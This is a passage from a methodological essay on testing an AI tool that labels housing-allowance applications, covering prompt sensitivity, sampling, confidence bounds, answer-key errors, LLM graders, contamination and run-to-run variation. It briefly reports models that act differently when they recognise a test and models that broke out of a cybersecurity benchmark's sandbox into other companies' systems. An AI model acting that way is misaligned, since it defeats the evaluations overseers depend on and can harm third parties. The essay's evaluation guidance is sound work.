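Part of the effect reported in such studies comes from the grading. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, not what it would write. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of scoring, and rigid text matching, with a language model that judges whether a written answer means the same as the right one. The study ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

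However, a stable average can hide answers that change with the template. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Hua and colleagues emphasise the other 73% as evidence that templates matter little. That is reasonable for ranking models, because gains and losses largely cancel out, but it would not reassure an applicant whose label depended on how the company had phrased its prompt.

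Instructions about the form of the answer can still lower scores sharply. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models on the same questions in five "wrappers", templates that ask for the answer in different forms. The experiment covered seven tasks, with 200 questions per task and five runs of each, and produced 140,000 outputs. The gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the tasks, was 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4. When the wrapper asked for JSON, a strict format that other programs can read, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with a formatting mark that the instructions ruled out, and the grading program could extract an answer from only 3% of its outputs. Across the whole experiment, after allowing for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a 10-point rise in the share of readable outputs went with a rise of about 8 points in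 accuracy. Mehta also capped each output at 24 tokens, which could be part of the explanation because it may have cut off some answers.

Such a collapse is just a quirk of grading if a person reads the output in real use, since a person would overlook a stray formatting mark. But if the benefits office's case software reads the label automatically, an output it can't read is a product failure, so the testers should grade with the same code that the software uses. The company can also use a structured-output mode, which many hosts offer, to force the model to produce valid JSON.

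The models in these experiments are all old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) reports a test on 100 electricity-grid calculations in four prompt formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right value in 37% or 38% of cases whatever the format, although its mean error ranged from 0.515 to 0.812. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best format on the 100 cases differed from its best on an earlier set of 50, and a single run could not show whether this was chance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 leading models in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts but could fail when a request was reworded. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also describes language models as highly sensitive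 to wording, though several of its figures come from 2024.

Punctuation therefore seems to matter less than it did in 2023, as long as the grader is tolerant, but rewording can still change an answer. The benefits tool's system prompt is part of the product, so the testers fix it word for word. They can't fix how an applicant describes a household, so the list includes wording among the varied conditions. If they try several prompts, readers need to know how many, because the best of six will look better than a typical one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing at least the exact template, the text-generation settings, the item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results.

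### Control against realism

The company could test the tool only on clean scans, all made on one machine. The audit office could repeat that test easily and would probably get a similar result, but both results could be wrong about next month's applications, because many applicants send photographs taken on a phone. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 1.5% of eligible applicants who send clean scans and 5% of those who send photographs. If 30% of eligible applicants send photographs, the overall rate is

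0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.55%,

and the tool misses its 2% limit even though it passes on clean scans.

Testing on the files that arrive at the office during the test week would be more realistic but harder to repeat. A second team would get different files, and if its result differed, nobody could tell whether the tool or the applicants had changed. For input quality, testers can get most of the realism and repeatability by putting photographs and scans into one fixed set of files, keeping that set for later teams, and reporting separate error rates for photographs and scans. An office where only 10% of eligible applicants send photographs can then calculate its own expected error rate, 1.85%, without a new test, provided its photographs and scans are otherwise similar to those in the set.

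Human behaviour is much harder to put into a fixed set. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) tested chat applications with scripted prompts and with people who wrote their own messages. NIST combined annotators' judgements of the conversations into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk that the application was not valid and reliable. In the published examples, a travel planner scored 0.72 with scripted prompts and 3.06 in realistic use. The score of an application for discussing television series without revealing the plot also rose, from 2.29 to 3.58, but a meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 3.56. The meal planner's script had only eight prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", so its high score may reflect the script more than how ordinary cooks would use it. Three examples from a pilot can't show how large the difference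 usually is. But because it went in both directions, testers can't predict real use by adjusting scripted scores by a fixed amount.

The draft of NIST AI 800-2 has four principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, external validity (how well results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimization. NAAIMES adopts the first three and turns performance optimization into a separate stage called capability elicitation, in which evaluators adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluation is meant to measure. On comparability, NAAIMES says that evaluators should always grade outputs the same way, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Giving two models the same prompt can be unfair if it suits only one of them.

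The purpose of the test also determines whether to measure the best performance or the usual one. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists both as legitimate aims. If the city were choosing a model to build a tool on, it would want to know what each model could do with a good prompt, but when it buys a finished tool, it needs to know how the tool performs with the prompt supplied. If testers improved that prompt during the acceptance test, their results would not describe the product on sale. The company's developers should do their tuning earlier, on other files, because NAAIMES counts tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb puts 20–30% of the cases in the final test and most of the rest in the tuning set. A final test of 400 applications would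 therefore require 1,300 to 2,000 in total, although NAAIMES adds that the absolute number of tuning cases matters more than the percentage.

Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. Testers would repeat every task, reword requests and introduce technical faults. This would bring some realistic variation into a controlled test, but at several times the cost.

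For whole systems, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) tends to favour realism. It recommends that testers use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and faithfully reproduce the behaviour of outside services. It also recommends isolating the test from live systems, which can make it less realistic. If the benefits tool looks up addresses in the population register, the testers need a copy of the register, and they have to add any delays that the real one has on the first Monday of the month. Singapore AISI acknowledges that the results are difficult to compare across deployments. Practitioners seem to accept this limitation. In a Singapore pilot described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants mostly used test data specific to their own application and rarely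 used ready-made benchmarks. NIST's AITE programme instead prioritises comparability, running submitted models on the same unseen datasets with the same metrics.

### What road-vehicle testing offers

Testers of automated vehicles can't try every combination of road, weather and traffic either. They work within an operational design domain, which the engineering society SAE International defines in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A domain can be narrow. The first version of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covered driving at up to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

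The manufacturer declares the domain, and testers then choose scenarios inside it and near its edges. They check that the vehicle drives safely within the limits and detects when it is about to leave them, so that it can hand over to the driver or stop. A safety claim then applies to the declared domain and does not cover, for example, snow on a country road.

The company could declare that the benefits tool handles applications in the national language, of at most 60 pages, scanned at 150 dots per inch or more, from households whose only income is wages or a pension. An ordinary program can check the page count and resolution before the file reaches the model, and send any file outside those limits, unlabelled, to a caseworker. The testers would include files of 59, 60 and 61 pages to see whether the check works. The declared domain is part of the tool's intended purpose, so it belongs in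 the manual.

The company must also report how many applications fall outside the domain. Otherwise it could raise its accuracy by declaring difficult applicants out of scope. If the limit on income types excluded every self-employed applicant, the city could not infer how the system treats self-employed applicants from a refusal rate of 1% for everyone else.

The method works less well for the text itself. Testers can measure rain in millimetres per hour, but they have no comparable scale for how unusual a letter is. An applicant might write that her brother pays half the rent in cash and sleeps there on weekdays. Her letter is legible, one page long and in the right language, yet it may be unlike anything in the test set. In driving, testers can often assume that a car that brakes safely in light and heavy rain will also brake safely in moderate rain, but sentences have no such middle values.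 Changing "my son lives with me" to "my son lived with me" can change the right answer, and rewording that doesn't change the right answer can still change the model's output. The difference from driving is large, but it is one of degree, because open roads also produce events that nobody listed.

The company should therefore set limits on whatever a program can check. For the content of letters, the best protection is to test a large sample of real letters and claim accuracy only for the population they came from.

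### The people using the system

Limiting the inputs does not account for the person using the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much difference that person makes. They gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten. Participants named the conditions that might be relevant and chose what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

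Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

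Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when tested without users. One reason was that people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when the chatbot suggested a correct condition, people often left it out of their own answer.

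The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% may overstate the loss of accuracy. A list counted as correct if any condition on it matched, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action does not have this scoring problem, and its gap was about 12 points, with no statistically significant difference for Llama 3. The participants were also acting out an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would do better.

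Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. The models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to how people performed with them. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios had no relationship to the real participants' scores. Predicting what people will do under this test condition therefore requires human participants.

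The benefits tool avoids part of the problem because it receives the whole application rather than a caseworker's summary. But a caseworker still has to decide whether to believe the label, and professional training doesn't guarantee a good decision. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

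The city therefore needs to test the tool alone on all 400 applications, as evidence for the refusal claim, and also to test how caseworkers use it. This second, smaller study should assign applications at random to caseworkers with and without the tool and compare their final decisions. The testers would include both new and experienced caseworkers, fix their training and the time allowed per file, and record whether the caseworkers knew it was a test. The misuse tests need separate conditions for caseworkers who accept every label without opening the file.

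### Models that recognise a test

Caseworkers may take more care when they know someone is checking, and a model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. The written reasoning of some recent models includes remarks that they appear to be in an evaluation. NAAIMES warns that cues in the input can change a model's behaviour, making the results a poorer guide to real use, where those cues are usually absent. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have an established way to measure how often this happens. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any such remarks alongside the results and to discuss how they could affect validity.

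Most published concern is about tests of dangerous behaviour, where a model could look safer than it is. A model has less obvious reason to read payslips differently during a test, but it might, for instance, work through a file more carefully. It could easily recognise the benefits tool's test files as tests. Someone may have replaced the applicants' names with labels such as "Test Person 14", every date may be a year old, and the system prompt may contain the word "evaluation".

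The testers should use the product's own prompt, replace names with realistic ones and list the cues that remain. They can then run 100 of the files twice, once with the obvious cues and once without, and count how many labels change. Labels can change even under identical conditions, so the testers also need to run the version without cues a second time for comparison. If the cues change no more labels than the plain repeat does, the testers have some evidence that those cues don't matter, though the model may still react to others they haven't noticed.

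## Choosing test cases and establishing the right answers

Even when every condition on the list is settled, the score depends on which applications the testers choose. To support the refusal claim, the test files have to represent the complete applications that the office will receive in 2028, and someone has to know the right answer for each test file.

### Drawing the sample

The testers can't yet sample applications from 2028, so they draw from a list of past ones (a sampling frame). The office's register for the latest full year is the natural choice, since a single month might miss the students who apply in September. The testers should include applications that caseworkers refused, because some of those families were eligible and the claim covers them. Housing rules also change, so the testers decide each old file again under the current rules instead of copying the recorded decision.

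They then number the applications, select a sample with a random number generator, and record the generator's starting value, called the seed. An auditor with the seed and the same register can repeat the draw and check that nobody swapped out the difficult files.

A random draw can still miss small groups. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a study of how language models amend patent claims, used 100 cases from a pool of 4,270, in which some legal grounds for rejection each made up only 6% to 10% of cases. More than a quarter of random draws of 100 would contain fewer than five cases from a 6% group. The usual remedy is to divide the population into strata, groups that do not overlap and together cover everyone, and to draw at random within each. The patent study was meant to balance six properties at once, and a stratum for every combination would have left too many strata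 empty. A program therefore picked cases one by one to bring the whole set closer to its targets. This method works for comparing models but suits the benefits tool less well, because estimating the overall rate requires knowing each case's chance of selection, and here those chances are unknown.

Suppose that 200 of the office's 5,000 eligible applicants a year have already received an eviction notice. A wrongful refusal would hurt them most, but a proportional sample of 340 eligible applicants would include only about 14 of them. The testers instead draw 100 from these 200 and 240 from the other 4,800. Each sampled applicant with an eviction notice then represents 2 people, and each of the others represents 20. If the tool wrongly refuses 6 of the 100 and 3 of the 240, the raw rate is 9 in 340, or 2.6%, which is over the limit. The reweighted rate is

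(6 × 2 + 3 × 20) / 5,000 = 72 / 5,000 ≈ 1.4%.

(In practice the testers would draw from all applications in each stratum and find out who was eligible only after deciding the files again.)

Each weight is 1 divided by the case's chance of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the weighted errors and divides by the size of the population. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also describes the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead and so does not require the exact size of the population. Compared with a proportional sample, oversampling raises the standard error of the overall rate only slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.70 percentage points, and lowers that of the eviction group's rate from about 6.3 to 2.4. The company should publish the eviction group's 6% error rate alongside the overall 1.4%, because the overall rate does not show that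 the group's rate is higher.

Testers can also oversample the cases that the system is most likely to get wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that when errors are rare, a plain random sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Ideally, testers would draw only the errors, but they can't identify those without already knowing the answers, so a practical substitute is to draw cases where the model is uncertain. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a model searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and gave each report a probability. The researchers sampled heavily from reports with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, and took 100 reports from above that range and 25 from below. After weighting, the 174 reports they checked represented about 6,800. The model wrongly flagged none of the 27 reports that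 did not concern a pregnant person, but the researchers did not treat its false alarm rate as zero.

### A small group with no errors

The benefits company could face the same situation. Suppose the manual also covers applications in a recognised minority language, and 26 of the eligible applicants in the sample used that language. The tool gets all 26 right, and the company wants to print "0% wrongful refusals".

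If the true rate of wrongful refusals were p, the chance of 26 right answers in a row would be (1 − p)²⁶. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.109.

A tool that wrongly refused 11% of these applicants would therefore still produce a clean result about one time in twenty. The normal approximation fails completely here. With no errors the standard error comes out as zero, and so does the bound. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred cases. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which they rest.)

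The manual should report the result as "0 of 26, upper bound 11%". Lowering the bound to 2% would take 149 cases without an error, so the testers would have to oversample this group heavily.

### Cases that belong together

All these calculations assume independent cases, and two applications from one household with the same tenancy agreement are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much such dependence matters on public benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. Its standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the correction added just 10%. The corrected formula is

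clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of cases, sᵢ the score on case i and s̄ the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different cases in the same cluster, such as a passage or a household.

For planning, a rougher formula is enough. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses one from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, in which clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1). Here n̄ is the average number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the 400 applications came from 100 households with four each, and ρ were 0.5, the variance would be 2.5 times as large, and the applications would provide about as much information as 160 independent ones.

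Whether the testers need this correction depends partly on how they drew the cases. If they picked applications one at a time from a large register, few households will appear twice, and the ordinary formula is nearly right for that register. If they pulled 100 household folders and used everything inside, they made only 100 independent draws. Landlords are harder to account for. A random sample reflects the mix of contracts in last year's register, but by 2028 the largest landlord may have introduced a new contract, which could change the tool's results on dozens of files at once.

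Testers who compute an interval by resampling their data should resample whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Corrections for clustering become unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

When the company divides its files into a tuning set and a final test, it should also put all of a household's files in the same set. If developers adjusted the prompt using a family's March application and the final test includes its June application, the tool may do well only because the prompt already suits that family's paperwork.

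### When nobody can say what the right answer is

The specification for the office's allowance calculator is what ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) call a test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding this for a given input. One example is the tenant whose brother sleeps at her home on weekdays. If he belongs to her household, his wages count and put her over the income limit, but the rules may not specify how many nights a week make someone a member.

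One remedy is a panel. Two experienced caseworkers decide every file separately, without seeing the tool's label, and a third settles the disagreements. The testers report how often the first two agreed, together with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each caseworker labels 85% of the files eligible, they would agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. They actually agreed on 94%, which gives a kappa of 0.195 / 0.255, or about 0.76. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, even if people rarely disagree, so the report should give both kappa and the percentage agreement.

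People following the same written instructions can still disagree. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, gave two outside coders the same frozen manual for recording what documents disclosed about AI evaluations. Agreement, measured by a weighted form of kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the items on the form, although it reached 0.84 when one coder repeated the work. The coders disagreed mainly about when an item applied, and less about what a document stated. Caseworkers might likewise agree that the brother sleeps there on weekdays but disagree on whether the household rule covers him.

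With 94% agreement, the panel disagrees on 24 of the 400 files. Dropping those files would remove the hardest applications and make the tool look more accurate than it is. The testers should keep them and report the error rate both with and without them. Where the rules allow either answer, the testers can accept both and state how many files this applied to.

Another remedy is to establish the answer first and then create the documents. A program invents a household with an income of 1,990, just under the limit of 2,000, and applies the housing rules to confirm that it is eligible. It then produces a payslip, a tenancy agreement and a letter containing these facts, and someone prints and photographs them. Testers can create as many cases near the income limit as they want this way, whereas the register may hold only a handful. But if a language model writes the letter, it may add a lodger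 who isn't part of the invented household, so a person has to check a sample. Synthetic papers also tend to be neater than real ones. The testers should report results for invented applications separately, because these applications cannot be selected from the real population and therefore have no weight in the estimate.

Metamorphic testing works even when nobody knows the right answer to any single case. It starts from a metamorphic relation, which describes how a change to the input should affect the output, if at all. Assuming that the city sets no minimum income, a suitable relation for the benefits tool is that lowering an applicant's income must never turn "eligible" into "ineligible". The test has four steps:

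1. Take 200 applications that the tool has labelled eligible, including some on which the panel split.
2. Lower the monthly income by 200 everywhere it appears, on the form, the payslips and the bank statements, and correct every total that depends on it.
3. Run the tool on the altered files under the same conditions.
4. Count the files that it now labels ineligible.

If an alteration that should not affect a file's label changes it, at least one of the two labels is wrong, but the test does not show which. The testers also need to rerun the unaltered files, since some labels change between runs anyway. A low count of changed labels proves little by itself, because a tool that always answered "eligible" would pass, as would one that always wrongly counted the brother's wages.

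ISO/IEC also describe comparing a system with an independently built alternative, which they call a pseudo-oracle. The city could type the figures from each file into an ordinary rule-based program and examine every case where its answer differed from the tool's. The program would not help with the brother, because someone would first have to type in the number of household members.

### Errors in the answer key

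Caseworkers make mistakes even on clear files. Suppose they record the wrong answer for a share e of the files, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. A tool with true proportion correct a will then get a measured score of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 98% and e = 3%, the measured score is 95.1%, so most of the apparent errors are the caseworkers' own.

The refusal claim is especially sensitive to errors in the recorded answers. Suppose that 7 of the 340 applicants recorded as eligible are in fact ineligible, and that the tool correctly labels 6 of them ineligible. The grader will count those 6 as wrongful refusals, which adds 1.8 percentage points to the measured rate, nearly the whole 2% limit.

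Mistakes shared by the tool and the reference answers raise the measured accuracy. If caseworkers have wrongly counted a child's grant as income, and the developers tuned the tool on their decisions, the tool will make the same error and the grader will mark it right. For the same reason, the panel must not see the tool's labels, which could lead it to repeat the tool's mistakes.

Errors in the answer key can hide large differences between systems. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites GSM8k-Platinum, a corrected version of a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

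The testers should re-examine all the files on which the tool and the key disagree, mixed with a random sample of those on which they agree. Re-examining only the disagreements would correct the mistakes in the key that count against the tool and leave those that count in its favour. The caseworkers who review the files shouldn't know which are which.

### Checking an automatic grader

If a language model grades the refusal letters, the testers have to compare its grades with human ones, and NAAIMES advise doing so on a representative sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such a comparison to correct the measured rate.

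Let q₁ be the share of correct letters that the grader accepts and q₀ the share of wrong letters that it rejects. If a share θ of all letters is correct, the grader will on average accept a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose people have judged 100 letters correct and 100 wrong, and the grader accepts 95 of the correct ones (q₁ = 0.95) and rejects 80 of the wrong ones (q₀ = 0.80). It then accepts 92% of 1,000 new letters. The estimated share of correct letters is (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 96%, so the error rate is about 4%, half the 8% that the grader rejected. With these values of q₁ and q₀, the grader's acceptance rate understates the tool's accuracy when more than 80% of the letters are correct and overstates it when fewer are.

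The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one, because q₁ and q₀ are themselves estimates. With n letters in the test, and m₁ correct and m₀ wrong letters in the comparison, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, far too large for checking a 3% limit. Most of it comes from uncertainty about q₁. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, followed by more human grading of whichever letters contribute most to the uncertainty. With 180 correct and 20 wrong letters, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. But if people graded a random sample of 200 letters without the automatic grader, it would be 1.4 points, so human grading is the better choice for a claim this strict.

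An automatic grader can still add information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method, PPI++, which takes the human average on the letters that people read and adjusts it according to how the grader's verdicts on those letters differ from its verdicts on the whole set. Testers who use PPI++ have to repeat the human grading for each new model. With the correction formula, they can reuse q₁ and q₀, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's letters. The formula is unstable when the grader is weak, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates have large effects.

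### Contamination

A right answer is poor evidence of ability if the system was exposed to it beforehand. Contamination occurs when a system gets information about the test answers other than by using the ability being tested, most often from its training data. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8k. Accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families.

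Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes. Keeping the test set private blocks only the direct one.

| Route | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the test cases themselves | The host trains its next model on the files that the company uploaded | Keep the files private and rule out training in the contract |
| Derivative: the material behind the cases | Testers write cases from published appeal rulings that the model has read | Use unpublished material, or cases that combine several sources |
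| Temporal: the outcome of an event | A tool that predicts rent arrears has read about the outcome (eligibility labels hardly have this problem) | Use events after the end of the training data |
| Distributional: a familiar pattern | Invented applications follow a standard exercise for trainee caseworkers | Change details that don't affect the task and compare scores |
| Acquired: an answer found during the run | The tool looks up the old decision in the office's case archive | Block access to the archive and read the logs |

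To check whether the tool relies on a familiar pattern, the testers decide before scoring how to change the cases, such as by using new names, different amounts or an added irrelevant sentence. They then report the scores on the original and changed cases with uncertainty intervals. A larger drop than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the tool relies on the pattern.

When a test is built from past applications, the greatest danger is probably that the tool will look up the office's decisions in the case archive, which holds one for every application. Instructing the tool not to look is no safeguard, because the test would then depend on whether the tool obeys. Isolating the tool can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment into other companies' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on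 whether the models obtained an answer key that way.

Detecting contamination afterwards is difficult. Some methods reword the questions and check whether the score falls, but *CleanScore* (2026) notes that these measure only the part of the effect that depends on the original wording. Others look for traces inside the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that one such method scored 54 and 52, where 50 is chance, on texts that had appeared once or twice in training. It recommends setting aside a random share of the cases when building the test. If the benefits company withheld 100 randomly chosen files and a later version of the tool did clearly better on the familiar files than on those 100, contamination would be the likely reason.

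The company can also draw a fresh sample of recent applications for every test, or generate new synthetic ones. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a way to test models for particular uses that combines private and synthetic data and stores the expected answers separately from the inputs. It adds that these measures reduce a model's exposure to the data but don't guarantee that there was none.

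### Blind data and repetition by outsiders

A neutral body can also hold the test data, as NIST does in its AITE programme, opened in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and model providers submit models, which NIST runs in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's name, score and measures of uncertainty. The *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all using images: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events.

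The city could in principle offer its housing allowance applications as a dataset to learn how leading models handle them. But AITE accepts very few new tests in its first phase, and a European city would need a legal basis for sending applicants' payslips to a US agency. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, so the existing tests provide little evidence of how well models would handle these applications.

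Secret data makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, withholds its live test sentences and publishes its methods, results and some examples. Its makers acknowledge that independent researchers cannot rerun the exact test and must rely on the published evidence. Cruz and Aji propose temporary secrecy instead. Organisers would publish a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) of the encrypted test, and developers would commit to a version of their model. After scoring, the organisers would release everything. Outsiders could then check the questions and the scoring, but the next test would need new questions.

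Google DeepMind has tried a technical solution, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test ran in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluators could not see the model's weights (its learned numbers) and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the prompts as unreleased ones from Singapore AISI and the industry group MLCommons. The environment ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google's hardware and the cryptographic proofs. The method also doesn't help a third party find a mistake in a secret answer key.

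*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists levels of access between fully open and fully closed, such as publishing the questions without the answers or opening the data only to researchers. The benefits company cannot publish real applications, because they contain people's wages and family circumstances. But the city's audit office could have lawful access to the exact files and repeat the test on them. For everyone else, the company can publish the sampling code, the panel's instructions, the hash of the test set and some synthetic applications. Another city with the same housing rules could then follow the procedure with its own files and check whether the tool meets the same limits there, though the score would probably differ because the city has different applicants.

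## Measuring how much results vary when nothing is changed

Even with the same files, the audit office should not expect to get the company's exact score. When the company's own testers reran the 400 applications the next morning, with nothing changed, the tool gave 13 of them a different label. The office receives nearly 5,900 applications a year, so at that rate about 190 applicants would get a different label if the tool processed their file on another day. Testers have to measure this variation because it makes the accuracy figure less certain and because it matters to the applicants whose labels would change.

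### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is its logit and the sum runs over all tokens. If "eligible" has a logit of 2, "ineligible" has a logit of 1 and no other token is in the running, the tool writes "eligible" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest logit.

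Testers can also keep the randomness but fix the seed, so that the software makes the same draws each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that other requests running at the same time can also change seeded outputs. In the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, the outputs changed in all 20 tests in which the other request used a different sampling method.

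An unannounced update by the hosting company shifts all later results instead of scattering them, so five runs in one afternoon will not reveal it. The testers should spread their runs over several days and rerun their twenty check files each time. If 3.25% of labels change between runs by chance, as they did for the 400 applications, three or more changes among twenty similar files would happen only about 3% of the time. That many changes would be a good reason to ask the host what it had altered.

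Live tools and graders add variation of their own. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous tasks, unstable outside services, rules for retries and timeouts, and loose scoring rules among the sources. If the benefits tool looks up addresses in a live population register, slow responses from the register could cause timeouts, which the testers would count as errors. To isolate the grader, they can store the tool's outputs and grade the same texts twice. The code that compares labels will give the same result both times, but a language model that grades refusal letters may give different results.

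### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At temperature zero nothing in the procedure is random, yet hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt. The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a sum of four numbers to show how other customers' requests can change that order. With figures added, the whole chain looks like this:

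1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a graphics chip works more efficiently on many requests at once. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. With one request, a kernel may split the sum between two processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both processors have enough to do without splitting, so each adds whole rows in order: a + b + c + d.
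3. The two orders round differently. Suppose the chip keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1000, 4, 3 and 3. Added in order, they come to 1000, because 1004 and 1003 both round to 1000. Added in pairs, they come to 1000 + 6 = 1006, which rounds to 1010.
4. The difference passes through the model's layers to the logits. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a different one may now be highest.
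5. The model reads its own earlier tokens when it produces the next one, so a single changed token can change the rest of the text.

Real chips keep more digits than this, and a changed token is rare. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers with a small Llama model, first one request at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of each answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most diverged again almost immediately.

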